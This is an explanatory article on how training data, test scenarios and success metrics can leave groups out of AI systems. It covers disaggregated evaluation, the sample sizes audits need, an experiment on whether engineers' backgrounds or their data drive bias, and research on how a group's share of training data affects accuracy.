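# Diversity in the training data, test scenarios and success metrics of AI systems

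## How data, tests and metrics can leave a group out

Most current artificial intelligence (AI) systems are built with machine learning, in which engineers collect examples and an algorithm fits a model to them. Such a system can work well on average but badly for a particular group, meaning any set of people or cases that share a trait relevant to performance, such as skin tone, age, language, disability or place. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lists examples from published tests. Five commercial speech recognisers made far more errors with Black speakers than with white speakers, and six object-recognition systems were less accurate on photographs of household items from poorer countries. Training data, test scenarios and success metrics are diverse when each covers the groups and conditions the system will encounter in use. Engineers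 choose them at different stages of the work and can leave a group out at any stage.

### From examples to a score

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes the sequence of steps in building and using a machine learning system. For a system that detects smiles in photographs, developers first choose a population of photographs and collect a sample from it. Each photograph gets a label, "smiling" or "not smiling", which is the target the model learns to predict. The developers then split the collection into training, validation and test data. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs on the training data come close to the labels. The developers use the validation data to choose between versions of the model. They set the test data aside until the end, so that the final score measures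 performance on photographs that played no part in training. Many teams also compare their model with other systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. The model often outputs a score between 0 and 1, so somebody has to set the threshold above which a photograph counts as "smiling". The system is then used on a population that may differ from the one in the collection.

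Training data can leave a group out by containing too few examples of it. A dataset collected through a smartphone app will underrepresent older and poorer people, who are less likely to own a smartphone. ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled images used to train a generation of image classifiers, took about 45% of its images from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. Classifiers trained on it did worse on categories such as "bridegroom" when the images came from Pakistan or India. Even careful random sampling does not solve this problem, because training minimizes the total error, and errors on a rare group add little to the total. Suresh and Guttag therefore expect a model to be less reliable for a group that makes up 5% of the population, even when the sample mirrors the population exactly.

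Test scenarios can also leave a group out. A test scenario is a defined situation in which somebody tries the system, including who is present, what they do, and the conditions. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a shop that counts its customers with a wall-mounted camera. Well-lit portraits taken from the front are a poor guide to how that system will perform. Poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test in good light may find no gap even if it includes every skin tone. Some tests also skip a stage of the system. Software cannot identify a face until a detector has found it, so a test that uses only images with already detected faces leaves out everyone the detector misses.

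The success metric, the number that builders, buyers or regulators use to judge whether a system works, can also leave a group out. If an office door uses face recognition, a false positive (a wrong "yes") admits a stranger, which is a problem for the employer, while a false negative (a wrong "no") locks out an employee. A report that gives only the false positive rate won't show that the system repeatedly locks out members of a particular group.

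A metric is also faulty if the target it measures against is faulty. Suresh and Guttag imagine two engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces, and she reduces the problem by collecting more pictures of women. Her colleague has a model that predicts the suitability of job candidates from ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and it marks women down. He collects more records of women too, but this doesn't help. The ratings were a poor measure of women's qualifications, so more ratings from the same source repeated the fault, and his model would pass a test scored against them.

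### What an average conceals

Overall error is a weighted average. If group *g* makes up a share *p* of the cases, and the system errs on a fraction *e* of that group's cases, then

overall error = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₖeₖ

where the shares add up to 1. Suppose that 90% of users belong to a group with 2% error and 10% to a group with 20% error. The overall figure is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 1.8% + 2.0% = 3.8%. A buyer who reads "96.2% accurate" gets no hint of a tenfold gap, or of the fact that a tenth of the users bear more than half of the errors. Barocas and colleagues take the arithmetic to its limit with 100 test cases, of which the system gets all 90 from group A right and all 10 from group B wrong. Accuracy is 90%.

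Reporting accuracy instead of error rates can hide how much worse a system works for one group. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial face recognition, has warned that readers grow indifferent to differences between numbers near 100. Accuracies of 99% for one group and 90% for another both look good, but the matching error rates, 1% and 10%, show that the system fails ten times as often for the second group.

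A published score weights each group by its share of the test set, which may differ from its share of the users. If the smaller group in the example makes up only 1% of the test cases, the published error rate is 2.18%, while the rate across all users is 3.8%. If the test set leaves the group out entirely, the published rate is 2%.

Developers usually get their test set by splitting one collection at random, so the test data have the same gaps as the training data. The group the model learned least from therefore also counts least in the score. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace part of the confusion about what a good score shows to the word "generalise". A good score on held-out examples shows that the model did more than memorise its training examples, but the model may still have learned a pattern peculiar to the collection.

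Even large modern image collections have such peculiarities. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reports an experiment in which models were each trained on one collection, then tested on held-out images from that collection and from the others. Loss, for which lower is better, was always lowest for the model trained on the same collection as the test images. On images from a collection called YFCC, the model trained on YFCC had a loss of 1.76, and a model trained on another collection, CC, had a loss of 1.97. On CC images, the CC model had a loss of 1.76 and the YFCC model had a loss of 2.20.

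Benchmarks still have some value. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that image classifiers largely keep their ranking from one dataset to another, but their accuracy figures don't carry over, even between similar datasets. A buyer can therefore learn which of two classifiers is better overall and still not know how often either will fail on the buyer's own users, let alone on one group of them.

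### Separate results for each group

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting results for each group separately, either instead of or alongside a single average. Medicine adopted this practice earlier, and the US Food and Drug Administration requires trial results by race, gender and age. In the example above, developers would see separate results of 2% and 20% instead of the 3.8% average. They could then track worst-group performance, the result for the group the system serves least well.

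Each group needs enough test cases of its own. Suppose a tester tries a system 60 times on members of some group and records no errors. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of 60 successes in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Sixty error-free tests are therefore only just enough to exclude a true rate of about 5% with the customary 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended a shortcut to surgeons who were reporting operations without complications. After *n* cases with no event, the upper limit on the true rate is 3/*n*, provided that *n* is above 30. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety specialists also apply this "rule of three" to age and gender subgroups.

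Under the rule, bringing the upper limit down to 1% takes 300 error-free trials. If the group makes up a tenth of a randomly drawn test set, the set needs 3,000 cases; if the group makes up 1%, it needs 30,000.

An audit can miss a real gap between two groups if it includes too few patients. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) built synthetic patient records with known gaps to find out when an audit of a medical risk model fails. Across 15 ways of dividing the patients, the size of a gap correlated only moderately with how often the audit flagged it (rank correlation 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement). The correlation rose to 0.78 when they measured each gap relative to the smallest gap the test could have detected with the patients available. That smallest detectable gap is larger when there are fewer patients, and only patients who have the disease count towards the rate of missed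 cases. If one patient in ten has the disease, only about 30 patients in a group of 300 count towards that rate.

Larger gaps are easier to find, since a gap three times as large needs only about a ninth of the sample. In *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a planted gap of 0.15 reached statistical significance in about 95% of runs when the group had 120 members, but in only about 9% when it had five. Below some group size, even the most lopsided result can't reach significance. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for groups of different sizes. For example, a system that rejects 30% of all applicants would reject both members of a group of two 9% of the time by chance alone, which is too often to count as evidence of a gap under the usual 5% standard.

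When an audit finds no gap, there may be none, or the group may have been too small to show one, or the auditors may have examined the wrong features. Roy and colleagues stress that the printed output is identical in each case. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* advises auditors to record such a group as unresolved. They can then collect more data or pool similar groups. If they suspect harm but will never have enough data, they can turn to other evidence, such as the features the system uses and the documented practice around it. This approach seems right, and it is much more honest than recording a pass.

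The shortage is worst at the intersections of groups. Suppose a system has an error rate of 10% for old men and young women, and 2% for young men and old women, with equal numbers of people in all four groups. Men, women, the old and the young would then each average 6%, so separate audits by sex and by age would find no difference. Barocas and colleagues therefore want results for combinations of traits as well as for single traits. But the number of groups multiplies with each added trait. Two sexes, four age bands, six skin types and ten countries make 480 groups, and a test set of 10,000 people would put only about 21 in each if it were spread evenly, which it won't be. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for this kind of analysis, lets users set a minimum group size and limit how many traits to combine. This is a practical way to keep noise out of the report, but it hides the smallest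 groups again, so the report ought to name them.

### When groups differ in their cases

Error rates for different groups can mislead even when there is plenty of data. For example, a model might misread 2% of easy X-rays and 20% of hard ones, whoever the patient is. If 90% of one group's cases are easy, the model's error rate for that group is 3.8%. If half of another group's cases are hard, because its members tend to reach hospital later, the error rate is 11%. The second rate is nearly three times the first, even though the model is equally accurate for both groups on cases of the same difficulty.

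Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, prove a general version of this. Even the best possible predictor will usually score differently across groups whose cases differ, and neither a larger dataset nor a representative one makes the difference go away. Equal scores are thus an unreliable sign of fairness. (Measures of fairness can also conflict, so that closing a gap on one opens a gap on another.)

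Pfohl and colleagues propose reporting a controlled comparison beside the plain group results. The evaluator reweights the whole population until its mix of cases matches the group's, computes the error there, and subtracts it from the group's actual error. In the X-ray example, the reweighted population also has 11% error, so the difference is zero and case mix accounts for the gap. They tried the method on US census survey data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. Differences in people's recorded characteristics partly explained the gaps in a model that predicted income, but generally did not explain the gaps in a model that predicted enrolment in public health insurance.

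However, a difference of zero does not show that a model is fair. Hard cases may be hard only because the training data included few of them, and a very bad model can pass the controlled comparison as easily as an excellent one. Reweighting also cannot correct records that were selective from the start. If a database holds only patients whom doctors chose to refer, and doctors refer one group later than another, the database does not show who is missing. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to state their assumptions about how the data came about, because these cannot be worked out from the data alone.

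A measured difference between groups sometimes comes from the test conditions. NIST found a higher false negative rate in face recognition for images of Asian people than for those of Black or white people, but notes that the cause may be a difference in the time between the two photographs in each pair. Testers can hold such a factor constant, for instance by testing only people without glasses, but then they will miss a fault that appears only with glasses. Covering a range of values for each factor within every group gives the firmest conclusions but needs the most data.

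### What "representative" means

People usually ask for "representative" data, but the word can describe at least three different datasets. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records from a population split 90/10 between two groups. If "representative" means proportional to the population, the dataset holds 9,000 records of the larger group and 1,000 of the smaller. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, call this a miniature. If it means equal numbers per group, the dataset holds 5,000 of each. If it means enough records of each group, the definition sets no ratio, and the number for each group depends on how hard its cases are to learn and how precisely someone needs to measure the result.

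Different ways of making a dataset representative conflict with each other. A miniature, which keeps each group's share the same as in the population, is right for estimating a population average, but with 2,000 records it will contain only about 20 members of a group whose share is 1%. Equal numbers make groups easy to compare, but 30 records from each group are still too few. Balancing several traits at once quickly uses up the available records. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite an attempt to rebalance the pictures of people in ImageNet that could manage only one trait at a time. Of the 108 papers they surveyed that introduced datasets at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021, 66 described their data in terms of coverage, the inclusion of every relevant part of the population, and 15 in terms of a miniature.

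For unequal performance, data are representative when they include enough examples of each group and condition the system will meet to learn from or measure, whatever the proportions. Little is lost if a test set doesn't match the population's proportions, because a tester can measure each group's error separately and then calculate the overall error by weighting the errors by the groups' true population shares.

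### The team and the rest

Much advice on the subject begins with the people who build the system. In its guidelines, CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, lists a development team with "different kinds of diversity" among the basic steps. It also calls for diverse training samples, warns against testing under ideal conditions, and includes accuracy within sub-populations among the metrics to consider. It does not establish whether having a diverse team leads to these other practices.

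Barocas and colleagues observe that people outside a development team sometimes have expertise or perspectives that the team lacks, and so find gaps it would have overlooked. A more varied team could plausibly find some of these gaps itself. But it would still have to produce 300 test cases after noticing that a group is missing, and no team member, whatever their background, can infer a tenfold gap from a figure of 3.8%. Chasalow and Levy similarly caution that people who make decisions about AI systems may fail to protect the rights of an affected population they resemble, while legal advocates from outside that population may have the expertise to do so. They are equally wary of designers who stand in for a community without consulting it.

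Real projects rarely show whether a diverse team is enough or whether builders must also broaden the data, the tests and the metrics separately. An organisation that hires more widely may also collect data more widely, so separating the two effects takes an experiment in which the team and the data vary independently.

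## The team or the data: an experiment with 400 engineers

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) come close to separating the effect of the team from the effect of the data. They gave about 400 machine learning engineers the same job and randomly varied the data they worked from. They also recorded each engineer's gender, race and score on a test of implicit bias about gender and careers, so they could check whether some kinds of engineer write less biased programs than others.

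### The task and the four groups

Each engineer had to write a program to predict people's maths performance from the biographical details on a job application. The data came from an OECD survey in which adults took a standardised test, so the researchers knew everyone's true score. Employers rarely have this information, because they never find out how well the applicants they rejected would have done. Each engineer ran the program on 20,000 people who were not in the training data, which produced 8.2 million predictions in total.

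A computer assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

- The first group received training data with realistic gaps. In their public registration of the trial, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe this as a "dataset of convenience" with a selection bias against women.
- The second group received representative data.
- The third group received the data with gaps, plus a non-technical reminder that the data might be biased.
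- The fourth group received the data with gaps, the reminder, and a short jargon-free paper on technical ways to correct for the gaps, such as giving some records more weight in training.

Most of the engineers were taking a machine learning bootcamp at a large research university and did the task as graded homework. They averaged 1.2 years of work experience. Another 60 were freelancers whom the researchers hired through an online platform, and they averaged 3.9 years. Within each group, the researchers also randomly varied the incentives. For example, some students needed higher accuracy to pass than others, and some could earn more extra credit.

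The researchers measured bias by comparing the predictions with the true test scores and by running an audit in which each program scored pairs of candidates who were identical except for their gender. Each check covers a weakness of the other. An engineer who deletes the gender column will pass the audit perfectly, even if the program scores women too low because of other details on their applications. The comparison with true scores would reveal that error.

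### What the data changed

Cowgill and colleagues found that biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Engineers with representative data wrote less biased programs. Differences between the engineers are unlikely to explain this, because the data was assigned at random.

A third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' behaviour. Those with representative data spent more hours on their programs and responded more strongly to the incentives. According to the researchers, they worked longer because an extra hour improves the result more when the data are good. An employer's bonus for accuracy will therefore probably achieve less if the engineers are working from poor data. This fraction is the only effect size in the four-page summary of the experiment, which does not state how many points of bias the better data removed.

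The effort finding also explains why accounts of the experiment seem to disagree. Klein (2020), in *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms*, reports from a seminar at MIT that biased data and biased programmers both affected the outcome, because data, effort and incentives reinforce one another. In this account, the programmers affected the outcome through how hard they worked under given conditions, not through their gender or race.

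The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mostly by reducing variance rather than bias. Bias here is a consistent error in one direction, such as scoring women too low, while variance is scatter from one prediction or program to the next. A company that only reminds its engineers about bias may therefore see its accuracy improve while most of the bias remains.

Engineers who understood the technical paper's guidance reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had warned when they registered the trial that programmers might misunderstand the new techniques, ignore them or apply them wrongly. The success of those who followed the advice is also weaker evidence than it looks, because engineers were not assigned to understand the paper, and the ones who did may simply have been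 better programmers.

The researchers scored every program in all four groups on a representative population, so an engineer whose program failed on women lost marks for it. This is a better test than many real projects use, because test sets are commonly split off from the training data and might not have revealed the failure. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of better training data when the test is already sound.

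### What the engineers' backgrounds changed

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that female engineers, minority engineers or engineers with low implicit bias wrote less biased code. This counts against the simplest argument for a diverse team, which is that people who belong to a disadvantaged group or hold fewer stereotypes will correct for faulty data as they program.

The researchers could randomise the data but not the engineers' gender or race, so women and men in the study may have differed in other ways that affected their code. About 29% of the 400 engineers (roughly 116) were women, and about 5% (roughly 20) were Black or Latino. A simple comparison of 116 women with 284 men has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. For the same chance with 20 people against 380, the difference would have to be about 0.64 standard deviations, which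 is large. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence against a big difference between male and female engineers, but it provides little evidence about Black and Latino engineers.

Background did matter in another way, because prediction errors were correlated within demographic groups, particularly by gender. Two men were more likely than a man and a woman to make the same mistakes, so averaging the predictions of a mixed pair gave better results than averaging those of two men.

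The reason is a standard piece of statistics. Suppose two programs make errors with the same typical size *s*, and the correlation between their errors is *r*. The typical error of their average is then

s × √((1 + r) / 2)

If *s* is 10 points and the two programs' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging reduces the typical error to about 8.9 points. If the errors are uncorrelated, it falls to about 7.1 points. At a correlation of 1 the programs make identical mistakes and averaging gains nothing. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

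This improves accuracy but does not necessarily narrow the gap between groups. If the training data lead both programs to score women five points too low, the average of their scores will also be five points too low. More generally, the bias of the averaged scores is the average of the two programs' biases. Since the researchers found no difference in bias between male and female engineers, a mixed pair should on average have the same bias as a pair of men.

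The two findings are easy to confuse. The technology news site VentureBeat first reported that the study showed white men were the worst at reducing AI bias, then corrected its headline and text because it had misinterpreted the paper. The corrected article says that individuals were all about equally biased, but still concludes that more diverse teams reduce the chance of "compounding biases". That is true of mistakes that differ from one engineer to the next, but not of a fault that they all get from the same data.

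The engineers in these "teams" each worked alone, and the researchers combined their predictions afterwards. Colleagues on a real team usually discuss their approach and build one program together, which could remove the independence that makes averaging work. To get this benefit, a company would have to ask several people to build separate models and then combine the predictions.

### Before the data arrive

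The engineers in the experiment received a dataset, a goal and a scoring rule, so they had no say in whether to predict maths scores, whom to include in the data or how to measure success. Most arguments for diverse teams are about these decisions.

The best-known version comes from the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York. In *Discriminating Systems*, West, Whittaker and Crawford (2019) argue that discrimination in the AI workforce and bias in AI systems are "two versions of the same problem". At the time, women made up 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google, and 2.5% of Google's whole workforce was Black. They argue that the industry's products fail the same people it excludes or mistreats, and that a narrow group of builders ends up deciding what a normal user is. They conclude that fixing biased systems requires fixing the workforce, and vice versa.

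West and colleagues review existing literature that documents an unequal industry and biased products, but they don't compare the products of more and less diverse teams. The experiment also shows that "requires" is too strong, because representative data reduced bias even though the kinds of engineer stayed the same. West and colleagues could fairly answer that somebody had to supply those data. The researchers knew about the gap and already had a representative sample to fill it, whereas in a company someone first has to notice that women are missing and then persuade the company to pay for more records.

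West and colleagues call for trials before release, independent audits and continued monitoring in addition to changes in hiring, and they want developers to ask whether some systems should be built at all. Much of their case concerns pay, harassment and promotion, and would hold even if a fairer workplace had no effect on the products.

CSIRO goes further on team make-up and recommends that data science teams be as diverse as the populations their systems will affect. Most teams cannot follow this literally, because ten people cannot mirror a population that differs by sex, age, skin type, disability and country. Some of CSIRO's other recommendations are more practical because they do not depend on who is on the team, such as contact with diverse panels of users and partnerships with civil society groups that can review a system. CSIRO describes diversity of experience as a "critical risk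 mitigant" but gives no measurements to support this. Its researchers Malik, Bano and Zowghi (2025), in *Diversity and Inclusion in AI*, acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on how organisations apply such principles in practice.

*The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people who worked on four AI projects at one software company in Brazil and Portugal. Interviewees who worked on sign language translation said a deaf colleague made the team reconsider its assumptions about how users would interact with the system. One said that this colleague's presence "completely changed the way we worked". Another interviewee's team revised a dataset to include people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches of skin, after finding that standard models had failed to represent them.

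These examples are more specific than anything in the guidelines, and they suggest that a diverse team might help when somebody notices an omission and the team then changes the data or the design. But the researchers did not measure whether the finished systems worked better, or compare these teams with less diverse ones. The interviews were not anonymous, and the researchers asked how diversity helps to find and reduce bias. Nobody reported conflict or difficulty arising from diversity, although other studies of software teams have found both. De Souza Santos and colleagues say that interviewees may have given answers they thought socially desirable.

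*Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026), which also draws on practitioners' accounts, lists a lack of diversity among developers and a failure to consider the diversity of users as separate warning signs of bias. One can occur without the other, since a team of similar people may study its users carefully and a mixed team under deadline pressure may not.

The closest thing to an experiment on these early decisions is *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026), a study of 27 pairs of software engineering students. Each pair ranked 24 proposed features for an AI system that would help a bank to approve loans. The researchers had classified the features beforehand as fair, unfair or neutral, without telling the students. Thirteen pairs had at least one LGBTQ member and 14 had none. Both groups generally favoured the fair features, but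 the pairs with an LGBTQ member rejected the unfair ones more consistently and made fewer mistakes.

The researchers formed the pairs at random, which is a strength because friends who share an outlook could not choose to work together. But they decided to analyse sexual orientation only after the sessions, when they saw that it divided the pairs into two groups of similar size. With so few pairs and such a late choice of trait, the difference could easily be due to chance. The design also can't separate the effect of a mixed pair from the effect of having one member who is alert to discrimination, because a pair with two LGBTQ members would also count as diverse.

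If the result holds up, it is compatible with the experiment on engineers. Judging whether a feature is unfair draws on knowledge of how people experience discrimination, while correcting a skewed dataset takes statistical technique, and there is little reason to expect people who have one to have the other. Magalhães and colleagues stopped at the ranking and did not test whether the better choices would have led to a loan system with smaller differences between groups. To find out, researchers would have to let teams of varying make-up choose their own data and success metric and build complete systems, then test those systems on each group of applicants.

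## How a group's share of the training data affects its accuracy

The engineers in that experiment received either data with a gap or representative data, so the results do not show how many records each group needs. Most people who build a training set have a fixed budget, so collecting more records from one group means collecting fewer from another. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) analyzes how a group's share of the training set affects the error on that group and on the whole population. According to the paper, small groups should usually make up a larger share of the training set than of the population. Later experiments complicate this advice by showing that some groups need hardly any data of their own, and that extra data from a new source can make a model worse.

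### A formula for a group's error

Error usually falls quickly with the first records and then more and more slowly. Rolf and colleagues therefore assume that a model's error on a group *g* is roughly

error on *g* ≈ σ² · n_g^(−p) + τ² · n^(−q) + δ

Each term stands for a different source of error:

- σ² · n_g^(−p) is the error that only the group's own data reduce. Here n_g is the number of training records from the group, σ² sets the size of this error, and *p* sets how fast it shrinks.
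- τ² · n^(−q) is the error that everybody's data reduce. Here *n* is the size of the whole training set, and τ² and *q* again set the size and the speed.
- δ is the error that no amount of data removes, for instance because some images are too blurred to classify.

The smaller the exponent *p*, the more records from the group it takes to halve the first term. It takes twice as many if *p* is 1, four times as many if *p* is 0.5, and 32 times as many if *p* is 0.2.

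If engineers train a separate model for each group, other groups' data can't help and τ is zero. If group membership is irrelevant to the task, σ is zero and any mix of records works equally well. Most cases lie in between. Suppose a model predicts salaries, and experience adds the same amount to everyone's pay but the starting level differs by group. Every record helps estimate the value of experience, but only a group's own records help estimate its starting level.

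### The share that gives the lowest average error

If the total number of records is fixed and *p* is the same for every group, Rolf and colleagues show that the lowest error across the population comes from giving each group a share proportional to

(γσ²)^(1/(p+1))

where γ is the group's share of the population. The other two terms drop out, because moving records from one group to another leaves the total unchanged.

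Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population and σ is the same for the group and everyone else. With *p* = 1, the exponent is 1/2. Raising the two population shares to this power gives √0.1 ≈ 0.316 and √0.9 ≈ 0.949, so the group should make up 0.316 / (0.316 + 0.949) ≈ 25% of the training set. With *p* = 0.5, the exponent is 2/3, the values are 0.215 and 0.932, and the group should make up about 19%.

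Over-representing a minority can lower the average error, even though the majority counts for nine times as much in that average, because an extra record reduces a group's error less when the group already has many. The following table shows an invented example with 1,000 records, *p* = 1 and σ² = 10, leaving out the other two terms.

| Minority records | Majority records | Minority error | Majority error | Average error |
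|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 10% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 250 | 750 | 4% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| 500 | 500 | 2% | 2% | 2.0% |

In the first row, one more minority record lowers the minority's error by about 0.1 percentage points, while one more majority record lowers the majority's error by about 0.001 points. Even after weighting by population, the minority record lowers the average error about nine times as much as the majority record. Moving records to the minority keeps lowering the average error until the two weighted gains are equal, at 250 minority records.

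In this example, a dataset with equal numbers from each group gives the lowest worst-group error, but its average error is no lower than that of the proportional dataset. The best allocation therefore depends on whether the builders want to lower the worst-group error or the average error.

A group whose cases are harder to learn should get a larger share of the training data. If σ² is four times as large for the 10% group, its best share rises from 25% to 40%. If σ² is only a ninth as large, its best share falls to 10%, the same as its share of the population. When several groups are equally hard to learn, the largest group's share falls the most. For a population split 68/30/1/1, the best training split is roughly 52/35/6/6 when *p* is 1.

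Rolf and colleagues warn that if the labels misrepresent a group, as the ratings of job candidates did in the earlier example, a better allocation only helps the model learn the wrong target. They add that if a group's best share of the training data is far above its share of the population, the model or its input features may suit that group badly, and changing them could be better than collecting more data. They also warn that the formula leaves out harms to the people whose data is collected, since targeted collection can subject a group to surveillance or take place without its consent.

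### What happened in five datasets

Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas on five datasets, each divided into two groups. For each dataset, they kept the size of the training set constant and varied one group's share of it from 0% to 100%.

The first collection, CIFAR-4, contains pictures of animals and vehicles, and the model classifies each subject as moving by air or by land. Overall error rose sharply when animals made up less than about 10% of the training pictures, or vehicles less than about 20%. The second contains photographs of skin lesions, which the model classifies as benign or malignant. Overall error rose sharply when images from patients aged 55 or over made up less than about 20% of the training set. The other three collections contain book reviews from two genres, records of online students with more and less education, and census records of women and men. Overall error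 on these three depended less on each group's share, though the best allocation still included some data from each group.

Overall error changed little as a group's share of the training data varied across a wide middle range, but the errors for individual groups changed considerably. Within that range, developers can therefore increase the share of records from the group for which the model is less accurate, with little increase in overall error.

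The fitted formulas differed considerably between collections. For the animals and vehicles, pictures of one group contributed almost nothing to accuracy on the other, and *p* was about 0.5. Younger patients' skin images added almost nothing to accuracy on older patients, but older patients' images did improve accuracy on younger patients. For the reviews, students and census records, the total amount of data mattered more than the amount from each group.

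The exponents also differed between groups within a collection, although the formula for the best share assumes they are the same. When they differ, the best share changes as the dataset grows. A figure such as 25% is therefore best treated as an illustration of which way to adjust and roughly how far, not as a target in a data-collection contract.

### Counting scarce records more heavily

Developers who can't collect more data can change how much the existing records count. In importance weighting, they multiply each record's contribution to the training loss by its group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the training set. A group with 10% of the users and 1% of the records gets a weight of 10. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, so the weights shift between groups as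 the model improves.

Neither method adds information about the scarce group. Ten records with a weight of 10 count for as much as 100 records with a weight of 1, but the variance of their contribution is ten times as large because the weighting also magnifies whatever is peculiar to those ten. Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that, unless the weights already suit the variability of each group's losses, a different combination of weights and numbers of records per group has the same objective with less variance. If a group's weight is too high, that combination includes more of its records and gives each a lower weight.

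The experimental results match the theory. On the two image collections, group DRO reduced group errors more than weighting did, and sometimes lowered overall error too. Weighting had little effect on the models for students and census records, and it made the book-review model worse. Both methods helped most when one group had almost no records, and helped less as the allocation approached the best one.

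Copying scarce records has the same weakness. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 9,000 pictures of land birds and water birds against land and water backgrounds, with some combinations of bird and background scarce. When the scarce pictures were copied until all four combinations were equally common, accuracy on the worst group was 36.6%, compared with 37.6% with the original data. Copying towards a calculated, unbalanced mix raised it to 54.1%. The paper also tested discarding pictures of the common combinations to reach balance, but the published figures for this cannot be right, because they put the worst group's accuracy above the average of all the groups.

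### Estimating the best share from a small sample

To use the formula, a builder has to know σ and *p* before collecting most of the data. Rolf and colleagues simulated this with the book reviews by taking a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each genre, fitting the formula to it, and calculating the share that should minimise the error on the worse-served genre. They then drew new training sets of between 5,000 and 40,000 reviews with that share and compared them with sets in which the genres had equal shares or the same shares as in the population.

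Averaged over ten repetitions, the calculated share gave the lowest worst-group error and did not raise overall error. But the individual recommendations varied widely depending only on which reviews were in the pilot. For a new set of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share of one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82%. For 5,000 reviews, it ranged from 0.02% to 4%.

Very different values of σ and *p* can fit the same few points almost equally well but lead to different predictions for a much larger dataset. Rolf and colleagues suggest treating the estimate as one signal among many. A cautious developer could collect data in stages and refit after each one, since the estimates were less erratic when the new dataset was no larger than the pilot.

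### Groups that did well without their own data

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, measured how much a group's share of the training data affects accuracy, for many more groups. They used chest X-rays that may show fluid around the lungs, images of skin lesions that may be malignant, and online comments that may be toxic. For each collection, they trained a model on a random sample, then fine-tuned it on sets of constant size in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They repeated this for 19 ways of dividing the data in two, such as into men and women, or into frontal and side-on X-rays.

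Leaving a group out of the fine-tuning data reduced accuracy for some groups but not others. The X-ray model did about equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. The skin model was almost ten points less accurate on images from one source when it was fine-tuned without any from that source.

Alloula and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results for each division. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, as a group's share of the training data goes from 0% to 100%, averaged over the two groups. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on positive and negative cases.

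| Data and division | All layers fine-tuned | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays: frontal or side view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| X-rays: portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| X-rays: age | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| X-rays: sex | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X-rays: white or non-white | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Skin: source of the image | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Skin: place on the body | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| Skin: sex | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Comments: mention of sexual orientation | 9.4 | 0.0 |
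| Comments: mention of race | 3.7 | 0.4 |

The effect of a trait depends on the task and the model. Sex made almost no difference to the X-ray model but a difference of nearly six points to the fully fine-tuned skin model. The amount of data may explain part of this contrast, since the skin model had about 3,200 images for fine-tuning and the X-ray model had about 22,000. When Alloula and colleagues repeated the X-ray experiment with fewer images, the model became slightly more sensitive to the mix of groups in its training data.

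Three common explanations for why some groups need more data are that the group was scarce in the original training data, that the model did badly on it to begin with, and that positive and negative cases were unevenly split. None held in all three collections, though the second and third were strongly correlated with sensitivity among the online comments. Adding data for the group with the lowest accuracy may therefore help it or may waste effort.

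### Latent separation

Their own explanation concerns what happens inside the model. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called its latent representation, and the last layer turns that list into an answer. According to the latent separation hypothesis, a group needs its own training data to the extent that its representations lie apart from the other group's. If the two groups' representations overlap, what the model learns from one carries over to the other. (The same question arises when a language model learns from text in several languages.)

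Alloula and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that had to classify handwritten digits, coloured red or green, as odd or even. Colour is irrelevant to the task, and the representations of red and green digits overlapped about as much as those of two random groups. Digits below five and digits from five upwards formed separate clusters, because a model can't learn from 3s that a 7 is odd.

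As the hypothesis predicts, accuracy on red digits stayed roughly the same however few the fine-tuning data contained, while accuracy on low or high digits dropped sharply as their share fell. The groups had the same size, mix of odd and even digits, and starting accuracy, so none of the usual explanations could account for the difference.

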